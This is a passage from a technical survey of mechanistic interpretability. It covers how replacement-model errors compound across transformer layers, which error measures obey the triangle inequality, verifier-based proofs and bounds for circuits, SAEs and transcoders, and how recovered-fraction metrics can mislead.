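One layer after the perturbation, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. An error of 0.4 is what two vectors of equal length would give at that similarity, because the squared distance between them would be $1 + 1 - 2 \times 0.8 = 0.4$ times their squared length. So the replacement model's response seems to have been about the right size, but its direction was off by about 37 degrees.

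The mismatch then grew with every layer. The direction got worse gradually, but the size could become badly wrong. The size error was worse for transcoders with more features, even though these reconstruct activations better.

Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation causes the errors in size. In the original model, normalisation divides the residual stream by a larger number when a perturbation lengthens the stream. Suppose the stream has length 10 and a push of length 10 arrives at right angles to it. The stream's new length is about 14.1, so the original model divides the push by 14.1, which gives 0.71. A replacement model with the denominator frozen at 10 gets 1 instead. If this happens at many layers, the replacement model will respond too strongly.

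Per-layer transcoders had lower squared error than cross-layer transcoders one layer after the perturbation, but over several layers, error accumulated slightly faster in the largest per-layer transcoders. Cross-layer features may help because they write directly to later layers, so a change passes through fewer replacements.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this decay seems to conflict with the success of many of their interventions. But those interventions are an easier test. The researchers change a feature, compute the resulting MLP outputs once, and hold them fixed over a chosen range of layers, so errors can't build up within that range. The direct effect of one feature on another is also almost certain to appear, because it is a fixed linear weight when attention is frozen, so only the indirect effects really test the graph. In many cases, the researchers also had to push features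 far beyond their normal values, such as to a negative multiple of the original activation, before the output changed. They suspect that the features capture only part of each mechanism. A graph can therefore be right about which features promote an answer but still be a poor guide to the size of the effect ten layers later.

### Do later layers damp an error?

The sensitivities in the bound are properties of the original model, and several groups have measured them by perturbing activations and measuring how later layers change. The effect of an error depends on its size, its direction and where it enters, so no single factor describes each layer.

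Small errors often have almost no effect on the output. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) gradually moved the activations after the first layer from one prompt's values to another's. The output hardly changed over most of the path, then changed sharply over a short stretch. The residual stream seems to consist of stable regions with narrow boundaries between them. Untrained models had no such regions, and the boundaries were sharper in larger models and after more training. A path between two prompts typically crossed only one boundary, even though hundreds or thousands of gates inside the MLPs changed sign.

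An error that stays inside a region therefore has almost no effect, while one of the same size that crosses a boundary may change the answer. Averaging sensitivity over many errors hides this difference. If 99 errors out of 100 have no effect and the last one changes the predicted word, the average is low, even though that last error is the one that matters to anyone looking for rare failures.

In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) studied the same effect in six language models from different families. They rotated the activation at layer 2 towards a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, and measured the change at the second-to-last layer. This change stayed small up to some angle and then grew. The flat part, called an activation plateau, is more pronounced when more layers lie between the perturbation and the measurement,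 so extra depth can help when errors are small.

The effect of an error depends heavily on its direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that the most sensitive directions had up to about 70 times the effect of the least sensitive, as measured by KL divergence. They also found that directions for concepts such as gender or wealth, computed from pairs of prompts that differ in that concept, caused larger changes than random directions.

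They then mixed two concept directions. If only a perturbation's size mattered, after adjusting for how sensitive each direction is, the mixtures that just reach the end of the plateau would form an ellipse. They found a slightly squarer curve, with an exponent of about 2.3 instead of the ellipse's 2, so for two equally sensitive directions, an even mixture has to be about 5% larger than either one alone to have the same effect. SAE feature directions gave exponents above 2 but below those for concept directions, while random directions and principal components gave about 2.

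The difference is small, but the result for concept directions held in all six models. It fits a theory that models store more features than they have dimensions, and so need to suppress the resulting interference without suppressing the features. If that is right, random noise in an SAE's error term would mostly die out in later layers, while a feature the SAE had missed would survive. Local errors of the same size could then do very different amounts of damage, depending on what they contain.

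*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) followed an injected vector through the later layers of a language model. The perturbed residual stream became more and more similar to the original, and its component along the injected direction decayed exponentially. The paper concludes that the network actively reduces perturbations, but two other processes could contribute to these measurements. The later layers may turn the injected vector into a change in other directions, which measuring only the original direction would miss. Ameisen and colleagues also note that the residual stream tends to grow in length from layer to layer, both in several model families and in their own 18-layer model. If the stream doubles in length and an error stays the same size, the error is half as large after normalisation and the cosine similarity rises, even though no layer has corrected the error.

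*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) suggests another reason errors are damped. Because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, a model may work partly like a collection of shallower networks, so damage to one path leaves others working. Self-repair, in which backup heads take over from ablated ones, is consistent with this.

Amplification depends on the task as well. In *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026) added a small push to GPT-2 models at one layer at a time, along a direction for a concept such as toxicity or irony. They then measured how much the final score for that concept changed. In some tasks, pushes at later layers had steadily more effect. In others, a broad band of middle and late layers was about equally sensitive, or the effect rose and fell with depth. Since the direction of the push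 differed from layer to layer, these results don't isolate how much each layer amplifies an error, but they do rule out a single fixed amplification factor for every error.

Nettasinghe and Joseph predicted these sensitivities by approximating each layer's effect on the last token with a linear map, then compressing the maps to 32 dimensions. For GPT-2-large, the rank correlation between the predicted and measured profiles was at least 0.99 on every task. It averaged about 0.77 for the smallest GPT-2 and 0.81 for the medium one.

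In a linear model, the effects of several errors add, so the interaction term is zero. Nettasinghe and Joseph used this to design interventions that spread a push over many layers. These interventions worked in the full model and usually took less total effort than equal pushes at every layer. Adding up separate effects therefore seems reasonable for small pushes along a known direction. But SAE errors are often much larger and point in many directions, and the strong interaction in Pythia-1.4B shows that the linear approximation can fail for them.

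All these figures come from sampled prompts and chosen directions, so they show only what usually happens to an error. The bound requires a sensitivity that holds for every error that could occur, and establishing one requires a proof.

### Training through the whole network

If some errors die out and others grow, it makes sense to train replacements on their final effect instead of their local error. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* explains that end-to-end SAEs do this by replacing the usual reconstruction target with the KL divergence between the model's original output and its output with the SAE swapped in. Some versions also penalise errors in later activations. For the same number of active features, end-to-end SAEs raise the loss less than ordinary SAEs do. They also use fewer features to represent one direction that varies a lot but barely affects the output after the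 first token.

But without a penalty on later activations, different training runs produce different features, and the altered model can reach the right output by a different route. Adding the penalty keeps the computation closer to the original. The layer-by-layer identity shows why a better output can come with less accurate replacements. Suppose one replacement's output is 0.1 too high, and training makes the next one subtract 0.1. The two terms cancel and the output is perfect, but both replacements misdescribe their layers. Ordinary training, on one layer at a time, can't produce this compensation.

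The fine-tuned transcoders of Lindsey and colleagues and the corrected neurons of Shabalin and Piotrowski are smaller versions of the same method. How well such replacements work may depend on how they were trained. For example, a transcoder trained on online inputs may rely on the errors of the transcoders before it and do worse when used alone. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) use a different method, which they found more robust than end-to-end methods to mismatches between training and evaluation. They split the model's weight matrices into many simple pieces and train them so that only a few are necessary on any input. The rest should be removable in any combination, even one an adversary picks to do the most harm.

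This approach deals with joint omissions during training, instead of testing parts one at a time and assuming that the individual damages sum to the total. It also keeps the original model's form of computation, so the pieces don't have to approximate an MLP with a different kind of function. So far Bushnaq and colleagues have applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which doesn't show how it behaves over dozens of layers.

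### Which measures add up?

The bound above adds the lengths of vectors. Researchers more often report KL divergences, which can't be added to get a bound in the same way. KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, the rule that the direct distance between two points is never longer than a detour through a third. If each of 12 swaps produces a model with a KL divergence of 0.01 from the one before it, the divergence between the original model and the final one can exceed 0.12.

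The table compares KL divergence with two measures that do obey the rule, using three example models that assign two tokens the probabilities $P = (0.5,\ 0.5)$, $Q = (0.9,\ 0.1)$ and $R = (0.99,\ 0.01)$. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. The Jensen–Shannon distance is based on how much a single draw reveals about which of the two distributions it came from.

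| Measure | $P$ to $Q$ | $Q$ to $R$ | Sum of steps | $P$ to $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.511 | 0.144 | 0.655 | 1.614 |
| Total variation | 0.400 | 0.090 | 0.490 | 0.490 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | 0.383 | 0.180 | 0.563 | 0.528 |

The direct KL divergence from $P$ to $R$ is about two and a half times the sum of the steps. $R$ gives the second token almost no probability, which adds a large penalty to the direct divergence because $P$ gives that token a probability of one half. The step from $Q$ to $R$ weights the same token by only 0.1.

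Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, prove that the total KL divergence can be arbitrarily large even when each step's divergence is arbitrarily small. As an example, they simplify a model of a room's temperature with two air conditioners by removing the influence of one air conditioner, then the other. With both set to their maximum, the KL divergences of the steps are 0.22 and 0.39, but the divergence between the first model and the last is 1.52. For the Jensen–Shannon distance, their theorem guarantees that the total is no more than the sum of the steps. In the example, the steps measure 0.2 and 0.22, and the total is 0.37, below their sum of 0.42.

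Cross-entropy and KL divergence can still measure how errors grow across layers. The changes in cross-entropy at each step add up exactly to the total change because the intermediate losses cancel, although a decrease at one step can hide an increase at another. KL divergence works if every comparison is with the original model, as in the ACDC search. A KL divergence of $D$ between neighbouring models also limits the total variation between them to $\sqrt{D/2}$. Using this bound to guarantee a total variation of at most 0.12 after 12 swaps would require a divergence of no more than 0.0002 nats at each step.

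Squared errors don't add either. Two errors of 1 in the same direction each have a squared error of 1, but together they make an error of 2, with a squared error of 4. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is a ratio of squared errors, so anyone combining FVUs across layers has to convert them to lengths first.

Besides the triangle inequality, Rischel and Weichwald's theorem requires that processing two things in the same way not move them further apart. They call a map with this property "short", which means that its sensitivity in the layer-by-layer bound is at most 1. The condition always holds for the Jensen–Shannon distance between probability distributions, because applying the same processing to both can't make them easier to tell apart. It can fail for distances between values. For example, doubling every number doubles the distances between them, including any error from an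 earlier step.

Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023), in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, chose the Jensen–Shannon distance for the same reason. They take the worst case over a set of interventions, so a small error in one step means the error is small for every intervention in the set. They also note that a simplified model with only one variable has zero error, because it contains no causal claims that could be wrong. A chain of simplifications can therefore have a small total error and explain nothing, and they add separate measures of the information lost.

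A newer measure, the causal abstraction error, averages over interventions instead. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) set variables in the simplified model, make matching changes in the detailed system, and compare the results. They also disturb the parts that the explanation treats as irrelevant. In one test with a hidden influence, the false explanation's error was near zero without these disturbances and near one with them.

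Méloux and colleagues state that valid simplifications remain valid when combined. If two simplifications have errors $E_1$ and $E_2$, the triangle inequality gives a limit for the two together:

$$E_{\text{total}} \le E_2 + \lambda E_1,$$

where $\lambda$ is the largest factor by which the second simplification stretches distances when it translates the first model's values into its own. The errors add at most linearly if $\lambda$ is no more than 1. The limit also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, which mean squared error does not, and the interventions for the two steps have to match.

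These results are about successive simplifications of a whole model, whereas a transformer's layers are successive steps of one computation. The triangle inequality still applies, because the hybrids $H_0, H_1, \dots, H_L$ are also a chain of whole models. If each swap changes the next-token distribution by at most 0.01 in total variation, 12 swaps change it by at most 0.12. This bound doesn't need sensitivities, because the changes are measured at the output. But measuring them requires running all 13 models, and the bound holds only for the prompts tested.

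The guarantee that processing can't increase total variation is of little use inside the network. On a given prompt, a layer receives one definite vector. Treated as probability distributions, two definite vectors that differ at all have a total variation of 1, the maximum, whether the error is huge or one part in a million. Knowing that later layers can't increase this figure therefore doesn't help us limit the error in the output. A useful limit has to depend on the size of the error, and nothing requires a transformer's layers to keep ordinary distances between activations from growing.

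## What can be proved about what an explanation misses?

The errors reported so far were measured on particular inputs. A proof has to cover every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody has run, so it must allow for anything the unexplained parts might do on them. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) treats this as another kind of ablation, which gives the unexplained parts the worst possible values for the model's answer rather than zero, a mean or a resampled value. If the model still answers correctly with those values, it must also answer correctly with the real ones.

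The result is a lower bound on accuracy, which a program computes from the model's weights. A separate mathematical argument shows that the program's output can't exceed the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. This removes a problem with causal scrubbing, where a false hypothesis can score well, because a false explanation here can only lower the bound.

### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The models have one attention head each and no MLP, and their average accuracy is 99.92%. The head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives, relative to the others, by about 3.4. The last number in the sequence also has a small direct effect on the output, because the model produces its answer at that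 position.

The simplest proof runs the model on all $64^4$ sequences (about 16.8 million) and needs no explanation of how the model works. It takes roughly $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations, and the bound it gives is the model's exact accuracy.

A shorter proof uses the model's structure. Gross and colleagues show that the model must be right on a sequence if it is right on a set of simpler ones, each containing only the largest number, the last number and at most one other. The number of cases is then on the order of 64³ instead of 64⁴. The bound falls to 95.3%, but the proof takes about four million times less computation.

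To make the computation less than cubic, the proofs stop checking the third number separately. For each pair of largest and last numbers, they assume that the others are whichever numbers do the most harm while staying at least some minimum gap below the largest. The proofs can also replace the model's matrices with low-rank approximations, which keep only the one or two strongest patterns in each matrix, and bound the resulting error.

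| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the mean-plus-difference step | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |
| Low-rank approximation of the last number's direct effect | $2^{21}$ | 63.3% |
| Same, with a cruder bound on the approximation error | $2^{21}$ | 0.0003% |

All six rows describe the same models, so the falling percentages reflect what the proofs leave unexplained. The last bound guarantees about 57 correct answers out of 16.8 million, whereas a model that always answered 63 would be right 6% of the time.

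The mean-plus-difference step doubles the sub-cubic bound. Suppose the model's margin for the right answer is a sum $f(x,y) + g(y,z)$, and checking every combination of $x$, $y$ and $z$ would take too long. Adding the lowest value of $f$ to the lowest value of $g$ is faster, but the result can be lower than the true minimum margin because the two values may occur at different values of $y$.

For example, let $f$ be 10 when $y = 1$ and 0 when $y = 2$, give or take 0.1 depending on $x$. Let $g$ be −10 when $y = 1$ and 0 when $y = 2$, give or take 0.1 depending on $z$. The large parts always cancel, so the sum never falls below −0.2. The shortcut gives $-0.1 - 10.1 = -10.2$. Gross and colleagues instead average $f$ over $x$ and move that average, $\bar{f}(y)$, to the other term:

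$$\min_{x,y,z}\,[f + g] \;\ge\; \min_{y,z}\,[\bar{f}(y) + g(y,z)] + \min_{x,y}\,[f(x,y) - \bar{f}(y)].$$

Both terms on the right are −0.1, so the bound is −0.2, which is exact. The step still involves only two variables at a time, but it keeps the known relation between the two large parts and takes the worst case only over the small remainders.

### Errors that might line up

This works only when someone knows the relation. Gross and colleagues say the main obstacle to short proofs is the opposite case, where leftover errors have no visible structure and pass through several parts of the model in ways nobody understands. Without a reason why such errors don't reinforce one another, anyone writing the proof has to assume that they do.

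Gross and colleagues show how much difference this assumption makes for the attention scores. The scores form a table with 64 rows and 64 columns, which the model computes as a product of four matrices. One simple pattern, in which larger numbers get higher scores, accounts for nearly all of the table. After removing the strongest patterns from each matrix, they multiplied what was left to get an error table. In one of the models, two entries in the same row of this error table differ by at most 1.85. That is small compared with the effect of raising a number by 1, which raises its score by about 7 on the same scale.

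Multiplying the matrices takes too long for the shortest proofs, so they tried to bound this difference with less computation or less knowledge of the product. In the table below, a matrix's largest singular value is the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector, and its Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

| Basis of the limit | Limit on the difference |
|---|---|
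| Actual value | 1.85 |
| Row-by-row limit, after removing more patterns | 5.67 |
| Largest singular value of the finished product | 10.7 |
| Largest singular values of the four matrices, multiplied | 43 |
| Row-by-row limit, taking one matrix at a time | 97 |
| Frobenius norms of the four matrices, multiplied | 2,732 |

All of these limits are correct. Multiplying the singular values assumes that each matrix's output points exactly where the next matrix stretches most, as the layer-by-layer sensitivity bound does for a whole network. With a limit of 97, the larger of two numbers is certain to get the higher score only if they are at least 14 apart. In a proof that also approximates the last number's direct effect, replacing the limit of 5.67 with 97 lowered this model's guaranteed accuracy from 63.5% to 29.3%.

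Gross and colleagues, who studied a model with only one layer, suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors don't build up across layers. If they are right, understanding the mechanism better wouldn't fix the problem, because the missing fact isn't part of any mechanism.

### Proofs about MLPs

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to a transformer with an MLP of 512 neurons. The transformer adds two numbers modulo 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11. Earlier work had described the MLP's inputs and outputs but checked what happens in between only by running every input.

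Yip and colleagues found that the neurons carry out a numerical integration. Most neurons respond mainly to one frequency $k$, and each has its own phase $\phi_i$. For inputs $a$ and $b$ and a candidate answer $c$, the neurons of one frequency together approximate

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\big[\cos\big(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\big)\big]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big),$$

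which is largest when $c$ is the right answer. Each neuron contributes one rectangle under the curve. (A further factor, which depends on $a - b$, scales the whole sum.)

The error bound uses only the curve's steepness. For the nonlinear half of the ReLU, the curve's slope is at most 2, so at a distance $d$ from a neuron's phase the rectangle's height is wrong by at most $2d$. Summing this over the neurons gives a bound that doesn't depend on $a$, $b$ or $c$, so one short calculation covers every input. For the four main frequencies, the bound is 48 to 70% of the integral's typical size, while the actual error is 3 to 5%.

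Most of the gap comes from errors that cancel but are still included in the bound. Where the curve slopes, a rectangle is too high on one side of the phase and too low on the other, and the bound includes both errors. Overlaps and gaps between neighbouring rectangles also partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues don't know how to calculate this efficiently. The interpretation still helps, since in other trained models that clearly followed the pattern, the median bound was 40%, compared with 85% for a naive one.

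This bound covers the integration but leaves out a smaller effect that also matters. According to the integration account, the model should have trouble with some pairs of inputs, because the factor that depends on $a - b$ is close to zero for them. But a formula with this factor accounts for 86% of the variance in the model's logits, while the same formula without it accounts for 98%. This is because most neurons also respond weakly to twice their main frequency, and this weak response favours the right answer in exactly the cases where the main response fades.

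*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) uses proofs to compare explanations of networks that combine two permutations of five objects. Two earlier studies had disagreed about how such networks work. Wu and colleagues build an idealised network from an explanation and calculate how far its logit for the right answer exceeds the others. They then prove a limit on how much the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones. Where the margin is too large for these differences to overturn, the real network must give the right answer.

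Neither earlier explanation gave a useful bound. The new one guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the trained networks, in a third of the time it takes to run every input through the network. For the rest, a low bound could mean that the explanation is wrong or just that the proof is loose.

### Bounding a transcoder's error

All of these networks do one artificial task. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove bounds for SAEs and transcoders that other researchers had trained on real language models. They call a transcoder $\delta$-equivalent to its MLP on a set of activations $\mathcal{H}$ if

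$$\|\text{MLP}(h) - \text{TC}(h)\|_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{for every } h \in \mathcal{H},$$

where the norm is the largest absolute value among the vector's entries. For an SAE, $h$ itself takes the place of $\text{MLP}(h)$.

The set $\mathcal{H}$ comes from replacing words in a sentence with synonyms and recording the activation at one chosen word for each version. It is the smallest box that contains all these activations, with a lowest and highest value for each entry.

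A verifier, a program that calculates what a network can output for a whole set of inputs, then finds an upper limit on the difference. It first works out the range of each neuron's input over the box, then replaces the neuron's curve within that range with a straight line and a margin of error. For example, if a ReLU neuron's input $x$ lies between −1 and 3, its output lies between $0.75x$ and $0.75x + 0.75$. These replacements turn each network into a linear map plus a margin of error.

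The verifier subtracts one linear map from the other before it looks for the worst case. Suppose that, for a single number $x$ between −1 and 1, the MLP is $2x \pm 0.1$ and the transcoder is $1.9x \pm 0.2$. The difference is $0.1x \pm 0.3$, which is at most 0.4. Bounding each network separately would give 4.2, because the two could then receive different values of $x$. The mean-plus-difference step avoids the same mistake.

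To see how loose the limit is, Ladner and Althoff also run an attack that searches the box for an activation where the transcoder differs from the MLP as much as possible. A valid $\delta$ must be at least as large as any difference the attack finds, so the smallest valid $\delta$ lies between the largest such difference and the verifier's limit.

The table gives median values for an SAE at layer 1 of Llama 3.2 1B. The bracket widens as the changes to the sentence get larger.

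| Change to the sentence | Found by attack | Proved limit |
|---|---|---|
| One synonym | 0.055 | 0.225 |
| Synonyms for all content words before the chosen one | 0.097 | 0.727 |
| Full paraphrase by a language model | 0.187 | 1.935 |

In GPT-2, the SAE at layer 1 has a proved limit below 1. The limits rise at later layers for both SAEs and transcoders, and are generally larger for transcoders. The differences found by attacks also grow, so the rise isn't just due to the verifier becoming less precise. Ladner and Althoff conclude that the replacements become less faithful with depth. However, $\delta$ is an absolute distance, and activations tend to grow from layer to layer, so some of the rise may come from larger activations rather than lower relative accuracy.

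Retraining GPT-2's layer-6 SAE with a penalty on the size of the verifier's error set lowered the proved limit by about 90% and reduced the average number of active features from 74 to 14. After retraining, the median limit was still about 50, and the limit exceeded 870 for a quarter of the test sentences.

The improvement also depends on the size of the box. In a separate test, Ladner and Althoff let every entry of the activation vary by the same amount:

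| Allowed change in each entry | Median limit, original SAE | Median limit, retrained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 | 30 |
| 0.05 | 68 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 18,102 |

For the smallest box, retraining made the limit almost three times worse. The limit for such a small box mostly reflects ordinary reconstruction error, so retraining seems to have made the SAE somewhat less accurate on unaltered text but more stable around it. The original SAE's limit grows about 4,700-fold as the allowed change grows 50-fold, which suggests that the straight-line approximations become very poor in large boxes.

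### Which features are certain to stay?

People read the features, but a small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that the same features stay active. The verifier can also check whether a feature stays among the top 20, which is certain if fewer than 20 others could reach its lowest possible value. For the layer-6 SAE, it can prove this for only 2 or 3 of the original top 20 features, and retraining improved this only slightly.

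Ladner and Althoff blame GPT-2 itself, whose next-word prediction changes for 21% of the single-synonym edits. That may be part of the reason, but the prediction stays the same for the other 79%. Another part may be that the box contains far more than real sentences. It lets every entry take its extreme value at once, a combination that perhaps no paraphrase produces. The attacks search the same box. In one example, the sentence asks how someone could culture a sample with laboratory equipment. The attack found an activation that removes all four biological features from the top eight in Gemma 2 2B, but it did not find a sentence that produces that activation.

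### From one layer to the whole model

Each layer's limit applies only to activations inside that layer's box, which the researchers built from sampled paraphrases. To cover a whole model, they propose showing, for each layer in turn, that everything it can output falls inside the next layer's box. The limits would then hold for every input in the first box.

This doesn't work yet because, at layer 6 of GPT-2, the boxes Ladner and Althoff can verify are about five times too small to contain the previous layer's outputs. A larger box would have more possible outputs of its own, so the next box would have to grow too. More computing time or retraining the SAE would help, but they think it's more realistic for developers to retrain parts of the language model itself so that its activations vary less. The proof would then apply to the retrained model.

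Even a complete chain would show only that each replacement stays close to the layer it replaces on the stated inputs. Bounding the effect of those errors on the output would also require proving a limit on how sensitive the later layers are to them.

### Circuits with guarantees

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, avoid this last step by verifying circuits at the output. They join the full network and the circuit into one larger network, and a verifier then limits the difference between the two sets of logits. They prove two kinds of guarantee:

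- **Input robustness** fixes the omitted components at constant values and lets the input vary. The circuit must stay within a tolerance of the full network for every input in a region around each example.
- **Patching robustness** keeps the input fixed and lets the omitted components vary. They may take any values that they would have on some input in the region.

Patching robustness is a worst-case version of resampling all the omitted components from the same input. It is less pessimistic than letting each component vary freely within its own range.

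Hadad and colleagues ran the same greedy search on small image classifiers with and without verification. The search removed one component at a time for as long as the circuit passed the test. Circuits from the verified search pass verification by design. The table shows how many circuits from the ordinary search would also have passed.

| Images | Input region | Patching region, after zero ablation | Patching region, after mean ablation |
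|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 46.5% | 46.4% | 33.3% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 58.0% | 55.7% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 38.0% | 40.5% |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 57.1% | 63.3% |

The verified circuits are about the same size as the ordinary ones. On MNIST, for example, circuits verified for input robustness averaged 15.8 neurons, compared with 12.6 for the ordinary ones. So the ordinary search seems to have chosen slightly the wrong components, or slightly too few. The verified searches took between 3 and 90 minutes, while an ordinary search takes less than a second. Verifiers also can't yet handle large models.

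Hadad and colleagues also prove results about how small a circuit is. Suppose a network combines six components with exclusive or, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The components compute

$$x_2,\quad x_1,\quad x_1,\quad x_1 \oplus x_2,\quad x_1 \oplus x_2,\quad 0.$$

The duplicates cancel and the output is $x_2$. The circuit made up of the first three components is correct, and removing any one of them breaks it. But removing the second and third together leaves a correct circuit with a single component. A search that tests one removal at a time can therefore stop before it finds this smaller circuit.

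This provably can't happen if adding components never makes a passing circuit fail. Requiring both kinds of robustness guarantees that property, provided that the patching region includes the input region and that any mixture of activations from different inputs in the patching region also counts as possible. The second condition brings back some of the pessimism, because it allows combinations that no single input produces.

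### A guarantee about the search

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, guarantee something else: that the circuit wouldn't change if the researcher had used slightly different examples to find it. They delete a random share of the examples, run an ordinary circuit search on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component enters the circuit only if the search selects it in nearly all runs. If $p$ is the chance of deleting each example and $\tau$ the required share of runs, the circuit stays the same under any

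$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

additions, deletions or substitutions, with 99.9% confidence.

The experiments on image models mostly use $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, which gives a radius of $r = 1$. Protecting against five changes with the same $\tau$ would mean deleting about 89% of the examples in every run, so the method needs a large dataset. With more examples, the experiments reach radii of up to 59. The method works with any circuit search and doesn't need a verifier, so it can be used on GPT-2 small as well as on image models.

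The certificate does not cover whether the circuit agrees with the model. Anani and colleagues only measure how well the circuits perform. On three language tasks, the certified circuits match the accuracy of ordinary circuits with 38 to 75% fewer connections. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the certified circuits score 95%, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits and 78% for the full model.

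On one set of difficult photographs, the full model scores 7% and the certified circuits score 94%, so the circuits aren't reproducing what the model does. They may have isolated the model's information about each class, but they leave out whatever makes the model fail. The test runs each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to every image would score 100% on crocodiles. A search can also make the same mistake on every version of a dataset, and the certificate would then guarantee that the mistake is stable.

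### Estimates without proof

Because worst-case errors compound so quickly, Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace proofs with estimates of the typical case. They refer to *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022) by Christiano, Neyman and Xu. Its starting point is that two quantities count as unrelated until someone shows a relation between them:

$$\mathbb{E}[XY] \approx \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y].$$

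Mathematicians reason like this when they estimate how many primes of some kind there should be before anyone can prove the number. They revise the estimate each time they discover a new relation.

The network $y = a + b + c$ shows how an estimate of the error differs from a bound. Suppose an explanation keeps only $a$, and all we know is that $b$ and $c$ are each equally likely to be 0.3 or −0.3. If we assume they are independent, their variances add, so the estimated mean squared error is $0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18$. If we then learn that $c$ always cancels $b$, the estimate falls to 0, but if we learn that they are always equal, it rises to 0.36. The worst-case bound is 0.36 from the start, and new knowledge can lower it but never raise it.

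The attention scores in the four-number task allow a rough test of the independence assumption on a trained model. The Frobenius norms of the four leftover matrices multiply to 1,932. If the matrices were random and unrelated, the norm of their product would be smaller than this by a factor of $\sqrt{32^3} \approx 181$, because each of the three multiplications sums over 32 terms that mostly cancel. That predicts a norm of 10.7, which is about 11% below the actual norm of about 12. The worst-case limit based on the same information is more than a hundred times too high.

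A bell-curve estimate of the error is less accurate for extremes than for averages. A norm of 10.7 spread over 4,096 entries gives a typical entry of 0.17. If the entries followed a bell curve, the largest would be about 0.6, but it is just over 1. A wrong answer is more likely to come from an unusually large error than from a typical one, so an estimate can match the average error and still underestimate the risk of failure.

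Without a proof, there is no guaranteed limit on how wrong an estimate can be. A false explanation can't raise a proved bound, but it can make an estimate look better. A selective explanation can do the same if someone reports the relations that make errors cancel and omits those that make them add. The independence assumption is least trustworthy when someone has a reason to break it, such as an attacker looking for inputs on which the errors add. Training can also break it by producing relations between components that no researcher has noticed.

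The argument for estimates is that a proof may provide no useful information. A guarantee of at least 0.0003% accuracy is true but useless for a model that is right 99.9% of the time, and the known ways of tightening it either need structure that may not exist or take as long as running the model on every input. An estimate computed from the weights might also account for failures too rare to find by sampling. If a model fails on one in a billion inputs, a million random tests will almost certainly miss the failure.

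A proof is already feasible for a small network, or for one layer and a narrow set of inputs, and it is better than an estimate when someone may be trying to cause a failure. Nobody has a useful proof for the combined error of dozens of layers in a language model. An estimate is more realistic there, but anyone relying on it should test it against measured errors, especially the largest ones.

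## What should an explanation report about its own gaps?

Readers of an explanation have to rely on measurements because there is no useful proof for whole language models. An accurate measurement can still mislead, especially when it depends on a baseline or an average.

### How good figures mislead

Suppose a model's loss is 2 nats, its loss with an explanation in place is 3, and its loss with the explained layer ablated is 13. The recovered fraction is $(3 - 13)/(2 - 13) = 91\%$. But a rise of 1 nat is severe, since it lowers the typical (geometric mean) probability of the right next token from 13.5% to 5.0%. The score is high only because ablating the layer damages the model so badly that almost anything does better. If the ablated loss were 4 nats, the same explanation would recover 50%.

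A rise in loss can also be judged by how much less training compute would have produced an equally bad model. When OpenAI's 16-million-feature SAE from 2024 replaced the activations at just one layer of GPT-4, loss rose by as much as if training compute had been cut by about 90%. The same rise corresponds to a larger cut in a better model, because each further reduction in loss takes more compute. The conversion requires a reliable curve relating loss to compute, and for many models nobody has published one.

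The mean recovered fraction was unreliable in the verb-agreement study of Gemma 2 2B that ablated and restored error nodes. For a circuit of about 1,000 nodes, the mean was 0.833 over 50,538 prompts. On many of these prompts the full model scored the right verb only slightly above the wrong one, so the fraction's denominator, the full model's score minus the baseline, was close to zero. If the full model scores 0.5, the baseline 0.4 and the circuit 1.4, the recovered fraction is 10. Averaging that prompt with ten on which the circuit recovers nothing gives 0.91.

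The researchers then kept only the 16,433 prompts on which the model clearly preferred the right verb, and the mean fell to 0.526. Some of the fall may come from the change in prompts rather than from removing the unstable denominators. But 0.526 didn't describe a typical prompt either. The circuit worked on about half of the prompts and failed almost completely on the rest, which a histogram would have shown.

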